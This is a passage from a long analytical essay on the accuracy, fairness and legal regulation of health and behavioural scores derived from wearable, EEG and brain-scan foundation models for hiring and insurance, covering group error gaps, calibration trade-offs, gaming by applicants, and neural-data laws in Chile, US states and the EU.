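If wrongly accepting someone costs an institution A and wrongly rejecting someone costs it R, its expected cost is lowest when it rejects anyone whose risk is above R/(R + A). An employer who thinks a bad hire costs ten times as much as losing a good one would reject everyone with a risk above 1/11, or about 9%. Most people just above that cut-off would have been good employees, but the calculation leaves out their lost wages because the employer doesn't pay for them.

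### When applicants differ from the training population

Population shift is a difference between the people and devices that supplied a model's training data and those the model is later used on. In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on PPG-GPT, a pulse model pretrained on intensive-care recordings. They fine-tuned the model to estimate heart rate from one source, such as hospital monitors, wristbands or smartphone cameras, and tested it on another. The smallest version's average error ranged from 17.6 to 35.0 beats per minute, and was largest when the model was fine-tuned on hospital monitors and tested on wristbands. Errors were lower when the training and test data came from the same source. A commercial watch would probably do much better, because the researchers cut the recordings into one-second windows, which hold only a beat or two.

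The wristband wearers were also younger than the hospital patients, with median ages of 24 for women and 28 for men, compared with 50 and 46. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) explains that age matters because stiffer arteries change the speed and shape of the pulse wave. The review also warns that medication affects the blood vessels and heart rate, so a device can report a misleading trend after a change in treatment. An insurer that adapted a model using older patients' recordings could therefore misjudge a 25-year-old who had just started a new drug.

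A model's accuracy on brain scans can depend more on the make of the scanner than on the patient's demographic group. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly similar accuracy across age, sex and race in detecting conditions such as dementia and cancer. Accuracy differed mainly between scanner manufacturers, for two types of MRI scan. Most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines, so the reliability of a patient's result could depend on which scanner the hospital uses.

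### Unequal accuracy across groups

Developers do not routinely check for such differences. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) reports that developers explicitly considered bias in only six of the models it reviewed.

The best-known evidence on race and fMRI comes from conventional models. In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) predicted behavioural and cognitive measures for 948 adults and 5,351 children in the United States. They compared African American and white participants matched on actual scores, age, sex and head movement. Among the adults, predictions were significantly less accurate for African Americans on 42 of 51 measures and more accurate on none. Among the children, predictions were less accurate for African Americans on 20 of 36 measures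 and more accurate on five.

In the children's data, the models underestimated cognitive scores more for African Americans and tended to overestimate their aggression and rule-breaking. A school or employer using such predictions would be too pessimistic about this group on both measures. Training only on African Americans improved accuracy for them, but it remained lower than for white participants, so collecting more balanced data may not be enough to close the gap.

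Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) published a newer analysis of the same children's study, *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*. They found larger squared errors for Black participants on 18 of the 20 measures they could predict, but the correlation between predicted and actual scores was higher for Black participants on 15 of the 20. Both can happen when brain features and behaviour vary more within one group. The researchers think this greater variation probably reflects unequal exposure to stress and hardship. A vendor that reported only the correlations could therefore appear to have no problem.

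Some people get wrong results because they are unusual for their group. Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, used fMRI to classify people as high or low scorers on cognitive tests. The models tended to misclassify the same people whatever those people were doing in the scanner. The models had learned a typical social and clinical profile of high and low scorers, and failed for people who did not fit it. For example, if most high scorers in a training set had been to university, a model might underrate a gifted applicant who had left school at 16.

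In EEG, the problem can start with the electrodes, which in standard caps often fail to reach the scalp through dense, tightly coiled hair. In *Design and Test Novel EEG Electrode Attachments for Type 4 Afro-textured Hairstyles* (Broor, Ogunniyi and colleagues, 2026), 20% of conventional electrodes failed to connect in tests on 17 adults with such hair, compared with 0.1% of electrodes with new attachments anchored in the hair. Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026) used brush-like electrodes and planned hairstyles with participants in advance in *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*. Data loss was similar, at 8.3% for 17 white participants and 9.9% for 17 from under-represented groups, though only nine of the latter had textured hair. Better equipment and preparation can largely solve the problem, but an employer handing out standard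 headsets before a shift may provide neither.

Optical sensors have a related problem because melanin absorbs light. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip devices on 903 intensive-care patients. England's National Health Service had given these devices to covid patients to use at home. Oxygen readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for darker skin than for lighter skin. But the home scheme told patients to seek help at 94% or below, and with this cut-off the small difference in readings led to a large difference in missed cases. When true oxygen was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 7.6–62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2–26.9% on lighter skin.

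The evidence on heart rate readings from watches is less consistent. Hung, Serwa and colleagues tested a Fitbit on 25 people in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (2025). During hard exercise, the average error was 16.5 beats per minute for dark skin and 3.5 for light skin, with no clear difference at rest. All eight light-skinned participants were women, compared with three of the nine dark-skinned participants, so skin tone may not explain the whole gap.

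In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) measured the skin pigmentation of 28 people with an instrument and tested three wearable heart-rate monitors on them. Darker skin added about one beat per minute of error on the SlateSafety band, which its maker markets for monitoring workers, and had no significant effect on the Apple and Garmin watches. However, the researchers removed outliers before this analysis, and 56–62% of those came from the 36% of participants with dark skin. The same participants accounted for 85% of the band's unexplained missing data. A model that fills gaps in its data, as SensorFM does, might therefore base more of dark-skinned people's scores on its own estimates.

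In one recent audit, pretraining reduced the gap in accuracy between racial groups. Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, predicted heart failure in 187,694 patients who had high blood pressure or a previous heart attack. The gap in C-index between the racial groups with the best and worst predictions was 0.028 for a pretrained foundation model, 0.050 for a conventional network and 0.055 for the foundation model's architecture without pretraining. But the conventional network was more accurate for Black, white and Asian patients, so choosing the foundation model for its smaller gap would have meant worse predictions for all three groups. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the gaps were statistically significant.

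Fine-tuning can produce accuracy gaps between groups in unexpected directions. After adaptation to hospital data, PPG-GPT made larger errors for men in wristband data and for women in smartphone data. Panchumarthi and colleagues tried a training method that gives more weight to the group with the larger error. In the smartphone test, it cut the gap between men and women from 4.9 to 2.0 beats per minute but raised the overall error from 18.7 to 37.0. Auditors should therefore ask for each group's error as well as the gap.

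### Why error rates and calibration cannot both be equal

Even with perfect sensors and balanced training data, two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict. One is that a given risk score should mean the same thing in every group. The other is that people with the same true outcome should face the same errors, whatever their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a score can satisfy both only if the outcome is equally common in every group or the predictions are perfect.

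The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's prevalence, y the average score of its members who have the condition and x the average score of those who don't. If the score is calibrated, the group's overall average score must equal its prevalence:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If errors are balanced, x and y are the same in both groups, so the two prevalences must be equal unless prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to satisfying both conditions only if the prevalences are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

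In Patel and colleagues' data, 16.4% of Black patients developed heart failure, compared with 10.4% of white and 7.0% of Asian patients. Because these rates differ, any imperfect score must fail one of the two standards. A calibrated score would be higher on average for Black patients than for white patients among those who stayed healthy, among those who later became ill, or in both groups.

The choice between the standards depends on the decision. A doctor offering preventive treatment needs calibrated risks, while a healthy person whom an employer turns away has more reason to care about false alarms than about calibration. Vendors can also choose whichever definition suits them. In *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025), most models met a weaker standard of equal treatment by gender, such as equal sensitivity, but usually failed a stricter one that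 also requires equal false-alarm rates.

### Gaming the recording

People have a reason to change their results once a score affects their job or premium. Suppose an insurer offers a discount for a healthy week of tracker data, and a customer lends her tracker to her sister, who runs marathons. The insurer could check whether the wearer had changed, since some embeddings can be used to recognise a person from week to week. But that would mean running biometric identification on all its customers to protect a discount.

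A genuine recording can also mislead. An applicant facing an EEG fatigue test might sleep for ten hours beforehand, drink coffee and pay a coach to help him practise. The employer would learn how alert he was on an unusually good day. People who could afford coaching would have an advantage. Published accuracy figures would not reflect the effect of coaching, because most research volunteers have no reason to seek it.

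Gaming also makes the remaining flags less reliable. In the insurance example, suppose 10 of the 40 correctly flagged people find a way to pass, while the 190 wrongly flagged people do not try because they believe they are healthy. The share of flags that are correct then falls from 17% to 14%.

Some ways of gaming a score could damage people's health. A worker who takes medication for depression or anxiety might stop taking it before a screening if they knew that watch data can reveal its use.

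### Disputing an embedding

An embedding is much harder for an applicant to dispute than a wrong date of birth or a medical record that belongs to someone else. If a company disclosed all 50 numbers in the woman's compressed SensorFM embedding and the weights of the depression probe, she could check the arithmetic. But she still could not tell whether any particular number was wrong, because the individual numbers have no meaning of their own.

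Experts cannot yet fill this gap. *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026) lists limited understanding of which brain-signal features the models rely on among the main weaknesses of existing EEG research. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* tests embeddings for 63 named features of the signal. This can help a developer learn what a model generally encodes, but a rejected applicant needs to know whether the model was wrong about her.

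Repeating the recording would help if a loose electrode or a bad night had caused the error. It would probably not help the people whom the models in Greene and colleagues' study consistently misclassified. Predictions about the future are even harder to dispute, because a healthy 40-year-old cannot prove that she will not develop dementia.

A useful appeal would therefore measure the trait without using the embedding. A driver with a high fatigue score could take a supervised alertness test, and someone flagged for high blood pressure could have it measured with a cuff. If no independent measurement exists, the institution cannot check its own decision either, which is a good reason not to let the score determine the outcome.

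### Comparison with interviews and existing risk scores

Defenders of these scores can reply that institutions already make many mistakes. Interviewers have prejudices and off days, and insurers' existing risk scores also misjudge individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the conflict between fairness standards applies equally to human decision-makers. If an interview correlated at 0.2 with job performance and a model's score at 0.3, the interview would put 56% of applicants in the correct half and the score 60%. Rejecting the score because it is wrong 40% of the time would then leave applicants with an interview that is wrong 44% of the time.

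This is a strong argument, so a high error rate alone cannot decide whether to use a score. But the argument depends on the score being better than the current method, and outperforming chance or another model does not establish that. Patel and colleagues, for instance, compared neural networks with one another, not with a cardiologist or an insurer's existing formula.

Errors may also do more harm when many institutions use the same model. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has about a 0.03% chance of being rejected by all five. If they all buy the same score and use the same cut-off, the chance is 20%. Interviewers share some prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but a rejected applicant usually has a better chance with a different interviewer than with the same model.

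A fair test would have interviewers and the model assess the same applicants. The employer would record each rating and score before anyone knew the outcome, and hide the scores from the interviewers. It would then hire a random share of applicants regardless of either result, because otherwise it could not learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers could set the cut-offs so that both methods reject the same number of people, then compare how many good applicants each method turned away, overall and in each group. They should also test whether adding the score to the interview improves on the interview alone, and whether a cheap direct measure, such as a work sample, does better than both.

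The applicants would need to believe that the score mattered, so that the results included any attempts to game it. The trial would also have to be large. If a condition affects 5% of people, 1,000 applicants would include only about 50 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A group that made up a tenth of the applicants would contribute about five cases, too few to show whether the score worked for that group.

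## What neurorights and neural-data laws protect

Even an accurate score can reveal something a person wanted to keep private. Lawmakers in Chile and several US states have responded by giving special protection to data from the nervous system. Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect mental privacy, mental integrity and related interests against neurotechnology. Most of the new laws define the protected data by its source, so they usually cover data from an EEG headband but not from a watch, even if both produce the same depression score.

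### The argument for special protection

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, set out the argument for treating neural data separately. Yuste, a neuroscientist, helped found the Neurorights Foundation, which sponsored California's neural-data law. Colorado's legislature gave similar reasons in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024). The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

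1. Neural signals reveal mental states.
2. People cannot control what their signals disclose.
3. Existing law leaves them exposed.
4. Neural data therefore need rights or rules of their own.

Neural signals reveal some mental states, but the most striking results come from conditions very unlike a job interview. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste cite brain implants that decoded the attempted speech of people with motor neurone disease with up to 97.5% accuracy, and an EEG model that identified almost half of 512 spoken phrases after training on 175 hours of recordings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1223* (2024) describes a decoder that used fMRI to produce text about silent films after the volunteer had listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner. An employer could not get these results by putting a headband on an unwilling applicant, and the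 evidence that neural signals reveal mood, personality or honesty is much weaker.

The argument for protecting neural data holds even though decoding is poor today, because a company that keeps this year's EEG recordings could run a better model on them in ten years. Colorado's legislature found that users are unlikely to understand how far companies can decode their data now or in the future. People also need some protection from decoders that don't work, because a wrong inference can lead to someone losing a job.

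The claim about control is largely right, since someone wearing an EEG headset can't choose to disclose drowsiness but withhold signs of epilepsy. But people have little more control over their resting heart rate or how they walk or sleep, and they can sometimes resist a brain scan, as the volunteers in the fMRI concealment test did. Lack of control is therefore a reason to protect signals from the whole body.

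The evidence of legal exposure is strongest for consumer devices in the United States. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report on the Neurorights Foundation's review of user agreements from 30 neurotechnology companies. Twenty-nine kept unrestricted rights to access customers' neural data, and most allowed themselves to share it with third parties. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive handling of neural data. Colorado's legislature therefore overstated the gap when it found that, outside medicine, such products operate "without regulation or data protection standards". The gaps that do exist often affect smartwatch data too.

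These premises support protecting any data that reveal mental states without the person's control. Advocates who want to single out neural data have to show that neural data differ in kind. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that brain activity determines mental function and that neural signals include subconscious activity. They also appeal to freedom of thought, which international human rights law treats as absolute, and conclude that data used to infer thoughts should be equally inviolable. But this principle would also protect a recording from a watch if someone used it to infer thoughts.

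*Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) compares neural information with genetic information, which already has its own rules in many places. The comparison is good, but it does not clearly favour a narrow definition. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act counts family medical history as genetic information, so it protects inferences as well as DNA test results, such as an applicant's risk of Huntington's disease inferred from a father's diagnosis.

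### Source-based and use-based rules

A source-based rule, such as a ban on collecting EEG at work, depends on where the data come from. A use-based rule, such as a ban on using inferred depression to reject job applicants, depends on what someone does with data or inferences, whatever their source.

Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, accepts that neural data needs protection but argues that protecting it is far from sufficient. Companies can learn a great deal about mental activity from other data because the mind and body are not separate. The SensorFM results support this, since a probe could estimate depression survey results without any brain recording. The neuroscientists Cohen and Halassa (2026), in *The brain is overrated, part 2*, go further, arguing that everyday wearables can often read the mind better through the body than through the brain. If they are right,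 a law limited to brain signals may leave out more useful signals from the body.

Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, propose regulating harmful inferences about mental and health states regardless of the data source. They note that heart-rate variability can indicate stress and that eye tracking reveals attention. Their article presents the consensus of a World Economic Forum council on neurotechnology. Oxley runs Synchron, a brain-implant company, and has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that apply only to neurotechnology. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and smartwatch makers would have a commercial interest in favor of such rules.

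In 2024, Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany proposed widening the special category from neural data to "cognitive biometric data", which also includes other biometric or sensor data that can be used to infer mental states, such as heart-rate variability and eye movements. The limits of this category are hard to set because typing speed, voice and sleep times can all indicate something about a person's state of mind. The category covers almost everything a watch records if it includes any data that *could* support such an inference, but works much like a use-based rule if it applies only when a company actually draws one.

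José Muñoz, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues for use-based rules in *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026). One of his concerns is that legal definitions of neural data differ from state to state, which complicates how basic research laboratories collect and share recordings. He thinks use-based rules can protect both researchers and the people whose data they use. A laboratory studying memory and an insurer pricing dementia risk might hold identical scans, and a source-based rule has trouble treating the two organizations differently without a list of exemptions.

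Advocates of neurorights have good replies. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste already favour a broad definition that includes some signals from outside the brain, such as the electrical activity of muscles, which closely follows commands from the spinal cord. They also favour precautions such as human-rights assessments and temporary bans on the most controversial devices until there is more evidence. A rule about how data is used cannot easily prevent a company from building an archive of it before anyone knows what it might reveal.

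Source-based rules are also easier to check, because an inspector can see that a driver is wearing an EEG headset but not that an employer has fitted a new probe to stored embeddings. However, a driver who loses her job because of a fatigue score is harmed just as much if the score came from a wrist sensor. For insurance, hiring and care, use-based rules should therefore be the main protection, with limits on collection as a backstop for recordings that institutions have no good reason to hold.

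### Chile and the case against Emotiv

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. The amendment requires legislation to set the conditions for using neurotechnology on people, so it contains no detailed rules for companies. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul approved a similar amendment in 2023, and that legislators in Ecuador, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay have introduced bills.

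Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator who had promoted the Chilean amendment, brought the first test case. According to Muñoz, Girardi bought a wireless EEG headset from Emotiv and chose the free licence, but could not access his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after a user deleted their account, and its privacy policy allowed it to share them with third parties for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data.

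In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It found violations of his constitutional rights to mental integrity and privacy. The court held that research needed specific consent, and that agreeing to the product's general terms did not provide it. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

The point about research matters for foundation models such as Emotiv's, because pretraining is often a new use of old recordings. If other courts followed the Chilean court's reasoning, a broad clause about research and product development might not cover pretraining on customers' EEG.

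Judgments in Chile generally bind only the parties to the case, so the ruling may persuade other judges without obliging them to follow it. Girardi complained about the storage, access and reuse of his recordings. Nobody had used them to infer a trait or to deny him a job or insurance, and the court did not have to decide whether the same protection applies to data from a watch. Muñoz, who describes the case in detail, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

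### The six state laws

Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut, Vermont and Delaware have included neural data in existing or new privacy laws. The table compares these laws. "Opt-in" means a company needs consent before it uses the data. HIPAA is the main US health-privacy law.

| State and start date | What it protects | Inferences | Consent | Employers and insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 7 August 2024 | Activity of central or peripheral nerves, apparently only if used for identification | Separate privacy regulations cover health inferences | Opt-in | Workforce data exempt; many insurers exempt as financial institutions |
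| California, 1 January 2025 | Activity of central or peripheral nerves | Excludes information inferred from non-neural data | Company may use data until the person limits it | Workforce data covered; data under federal financial-privacy law exempt |
| Montana, 1 October 2025 | Activity of central or peripheral nerves, and data captured by neurotechnology | Excludes physical effects such as breathing rate | Separate express consent for several uses | Workforce data covered; disclosure to employers and some insurers needs express consent |
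| Connecticut, 1 July 2026 | Activity of the central nervous system only | No exclusion; health inferences covered separately | Opt-in | Workforce data and licensed insurers exempt |
| Delaware, 1 January 2027 | Neural data as a named sensitive category | Sensitive if used to reveal a sensitive category | Opt-in, and use must be necessary and proportionate | Workforce data covered only for reports used in major decisions; several insurance exemptions |
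| Vermont, 1 January 2028 | Activity of the central nervous system only | Health data covered separately | Opt-in, and use must be reasonably necessary | A consumer law; health information under HIPAA exempt |

Colorado's law may protect much less than its findings suggest. It treats neural data as sensitive only as a type of "biological data", which it defines as data used or intended to be used for identification. Victory (2025) points out in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* that companies do not currently use neural data to identify people, so the law may cover few if any consumer products. A wider reading is possible, because the text states without qualification that biological data includes neural data, and the legislature's declaration lists neural data separately without mentioning identification. The attorney general or a court would have to decide which reading applies.

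California defines neural data broadly, but companies can use the data until a customer tells them to stop. Victory notes that the stricter rules apply only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about the customer. Scoring someone for depression or fatigue would meet that condition. California is also unusual in covering employees (Mathews, 2025, *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*). Most other states protect consumers but not employees.

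Montana has the most direct rule on giving neural data to insurers and employers. Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025), a company needs a consumer's express consent before disclosing neurotechnology data to a health, life or long-term care insurer, or to the consumer's employer. But an applicant who needs insurance may feel unable to refuse consent, and the rule does not apply to an employer that records the data itself, because no other company is disclosing it.

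A drafting problem could weaken Montana's law further. The legislature added neural data to an act on genetic privacy but kept the old definition of "entity", an organisation that sells genetic tests or handles genetic data. Read literally, the act would impose no duties on a headband company that handles only EEG. Mathews describes the law as applying to any entity that handles Montana residents' neural data, while Victory warns that the old definition may greatly narrow it. Victory's reading fits the words better, though it would defeat much of the amendment's purpose.

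Connecticut's law covers fewer nerves but is broader in other ways. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) protects "consumer health data", which includes any personal data, whatever its source, that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or status. The act's list of significant decisions includes insurance, employment and health care, but its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. The act therefore gives little help to an employee required to wear a headset, though someone who buys a headband for herself has a better claim against its maker.

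Vermont's governor signed the state's consumer privacy law on 16 June 2026, according to Koley Jessen's *Vermont Becomes 24th State to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*. The law applies to any company that handles the sensitive data of at least 3,000 Vermont consumers, whatever its revenue. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* explains that, even with consent, a company's use of the data must be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected. A company that collected EEG for a focus-training app could argue that training a model to improve the app meets this test. It would find it harder to justify training a general model that it licensed to insurers. Companies can avoid the limit by properly de-identifying the data, so technical evidence on re-identification is legally important.

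Vermont also enacted H.814, which recognises rights to mental and neural data privacy and to freedom of thought but does not make them enforceable. Legislators removed the operative rules before passing it, leaving an instruction for a state advisory council to study the subject and report by 15 January 2027.

Delaware's law comes closest to a use-based rule. Governor Matt Meyer signed it on 2 September 2026, and Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) calls its treatment of inferences the most consequential change. An inference becomes sensitive when a company uses it to "reveal or identify" a sensitive category, such as pregnancy. A company could need consent for a pregnancy prediction even if it made the prediction only from step counts and heart rate.

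The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* describes new legal duties for companies that send a "report" about a Delaware resident to a third party for use in a major decision, including one about a job, insurance or health care. A report can be a summary, a recommendation or an automated decision. The company must have a contract requiring the recipient to tell the person about any adverse action, describe the data used and offer human review where feasible. The person can also ask the company for the data it holds, correct mistakes and learn who received reports in the previous 24 months.

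These duties apply to job applicants and employees, whom most of Delaware's privacy law leaves out. Only disclosure to a third party triggers them, so they would not apply to an employer that computed a score from its own recordings and kept it in-house. Insurers have several exemptions, and reports that comply with the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act fall outside the new rules. The right to correct data would help someone whose file contained another person's diagnosis, but it is less clear what correcting an embedding would mean.

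### An EEG headband, a watch and an inferred trait

If a company sells an EEG headband for meditation and uses the recordings to estimate its customers' stress, those recordings are neural data under the California, Connecticut and Vermont definitions. EEG devices are the most obvious target of all six laws. Connecticut already requires consent, and Delaware and Vermont will when their laws take effect. In California, customers can tell the company to limit its use of the data. In Colorado, the result depends on the dispute about identification, and in Montana, it depends on whether a company without genetic data counts as an "entity".

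Most of these states would protect the wearer less if an employer supplied the same headband. California's law would still cover the recordings, but its right to limit the use of sensitive data allows uses needed to provide a service that people reasonably expect. A haulage company might argue that drivers expect a fatigue headset to measure fatigue, but it could hardly argue that they expect it to produce a depression score from the same recordings.

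A watch's measurements of heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, are unlikely to count as neural data in California. The committee's analysis classes pupil dilation and breathing rate as non-neural effects of nerve activity, and Montana has written the same distinction into its law. A very literal reader might still call heart-rate variability a measurement of the peripheral nervous system, because nerves outside the brain and spinal cord help control the heart. Connecticut and Vermont count only measurements of the central nervous system. Mathews nevertheless advises companies to include heart-rate variability in their inventories of neural data when they use it to infer mental states, which is sensible caution.

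California's distinction is hard to defend scientifically. The committee counted fMRI as neural data, even though it measures blood oxygen, because the change occurs near the active neurons. A pulse sensor also measures an effect of nerve activity on blood, but at the wrist. Distance from the brain may be a reasonable way to keep the category manageable, but it doesn't determine which measurement reveals more about a person.

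The watch data can still receive protection as health data. If the company uses heart-rate variability to identify depression, Connecticut law treats the data as consumer health data. California law separately protects information that a company collects and analyses about someone's health. Protection for a general stress score is less certain, because stress is not necessarily a health condition. In Colorado, physiological data count as biological data when a company uses them for identification. An insurer that used the data to check whether a customer was the person wearing her watch might therefore trigger the law, but estimating her stress would not meet this definition.

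How the law classifies an embedding, or a prediction made from one, depends on the signal and the trait being predicted. An EEG embedding is probably still neural data, because it is information generated by measuring the nervous system. It is less clear whether a later prediction is too, and Szoszkiewicz and Yuste note that definitions only sometimes include inferences. A depression score computed from a watch embedding is probably health data in most of the six states. A conscientiousness score from the same embedding usually does not fall into any sensitive category. In California it is ordinary personal information, because the state's privacy law covers inferences about people's psychology, intelligence and aptitudes.

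An embedding can also combine sources, as SleepFM's do, so that nobody can identify which numbers came from the brain. If a company offered such a model to consumers, a source-based law would have to either treat the whole embedding as neural or let the company remove the legal label by mixing signals. Treating it all as neural seems better, since the EEG still contributes to every prediction. Delaware avoids part of this problem. If a vendor sent an employer a conscientiousness score for a hiring decision, the rules on reports would apply whatever sensor the score came from.

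### The MIND Act

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would direct the FTC to study how companies collect and use neural data and to recommend rules. The study would also cover signals such as heart-rate variability and eye movements when companies can use them to infer mental states. The bill itself would not stop insurers or employers from using any of this data.

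In November 2026, Antonopoulos still described federal protection as spread across separate agencies and regulations, which suggests that the bill had not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Neural and physiological data under the GDPR

The European Union regulates neural data mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any information about an identifiable person. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste think it offers stronger protection than the laws of many other places, although it never mentions neurotechnology and lawyers dispute how some of its provisions apply. A company must have a legal basis for using personal data and generally cannot reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one.

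Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, such as health data, unless an exception applies, for example explicit consent or medical care. Neural data are not a listed category, but they count as health data when they reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, and as special-category biometric data when someone uses them to identify a person uniquely. A hospital EEG clearly qualifies as health data, while a recording from a gaming headset might not, at least until the company looks for signs of illness in it.

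The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories to include some inferences. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing a partner's name could reveal sexual orientation and so fall under Article 9. By the same reasoning, a depression score computed from watch data should count as health data even if it is an estimate. A conscientiousness score would be personal data but would not belong to a special category.

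Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that under this approach, it becomes nearly impossible to decide which data are sensitive if AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. Consent also loses much of its meaning, because people agree to disclose what a privacy notice describes, not what a model later infers. For example, a watch owner could hardly have guessed that one of the 35 SensorFM probes would predict Medicaid coverage.

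The GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends less on these categories. Article 22 generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include some contracts and explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A vendor that sold health-risk scores to insurers could face the same argument. An institution might avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, if that person does more than approve the score.

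Consent is a weak basis for using neural and physiological data at work, because European regulators doubt that employees can refuse freely. The EU's AI Act also bans most uses of AI to infer emotions in the workplace.

Removing names takes data outside the GDPR only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in it. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that the same coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people. For example, a set of movement recordings might be anonymous to a university that has no way to name anyone, but personal data for an insurer that holds named recordings of the same people.

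### What international recommendations add

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UNESCO warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes that the Recommendation highlights how unequal power at work can undermine consent, but imposes no enforceable prohibitions. The paper also describes a tension in the emphasis on consent, since people may not understand or control what companies infer about their minds.

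The 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) encourages policies that stop brain data from being used to discriminate against people or exclude them inappropriately, including in insurance and employment. This principle applies to how data is used, but it covers only brain data. OECD recommendations carry political weight but do not bind governments, and an applicant could not sue an insurer for ignoring one.

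According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the UN Secretary-General's 2026 report focuses on justice systems. The report warns against treating brain signals as direct evidence of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness, and notes that devices that record these signals are entering or may enter workplaces. It calls for scientific validation and a ban on coercive and abusive uses. An employer's lie-detection headset would raise the same concerns, but the report advises governments and does not prohibit such a device.

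The European Group on Ethics statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism can also influence the European Commission's proposals but creates no duties for companies. Council of Europe guidelines on neural data are not binding either, but they have a stronger legal basis because they help interpret Convention 108, a data-protection treaty that binds the countries that have ratified it. A worker could cite the guidelines to support a claim under national data-protection law, but could not rely on them alone.

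## Insurance: pricing and refusing risk

US law stops most health insurers from charging people more because they are ill, but it lets life, disability and long-term care insurers do so. A score computed from watch or headset data would therefore matter most in those three markets. Life insurers can already get mortality scores based on wearable data, but no insurer is publicly known to use a neural or wearable foundation model.

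### Where body data enter a policy

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to accept an applicant and which risk class to put them in. Insurers have long used physiological measurements to make this decision. Bahna-Nolan, Gramelspacher and colleagues (2025), in *Reclassifying mortality risk*, list cholesterol, blood pressure and body mass index among life insurers' usual criteria, alongside smoking and family history. In pricing, the insurer sets the premium for each class based on the claims it expects. An applicant whose blood pressure moves her from the best class to the second-best pays more because that class as a whole has a higher death rate.

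Wellness discounts mostly reward what customers do after they buy a policy. In 2018 the US life insurer John Hancock announced that all its policies would include Vitality, a programme that rewards tracked exercise. The health insurer UnitedHealthcare has paid members of some employer plans for meeting daily walking goals. Such programmes mostly use simple totals, but YuLife, which insures employers' staff, has announced a broader "YuScore". According to FF News, the score combines AI with wearable data to monitor employees' wellbeing continuously, so that employers can prevent illness and YuLife can manage its risk.

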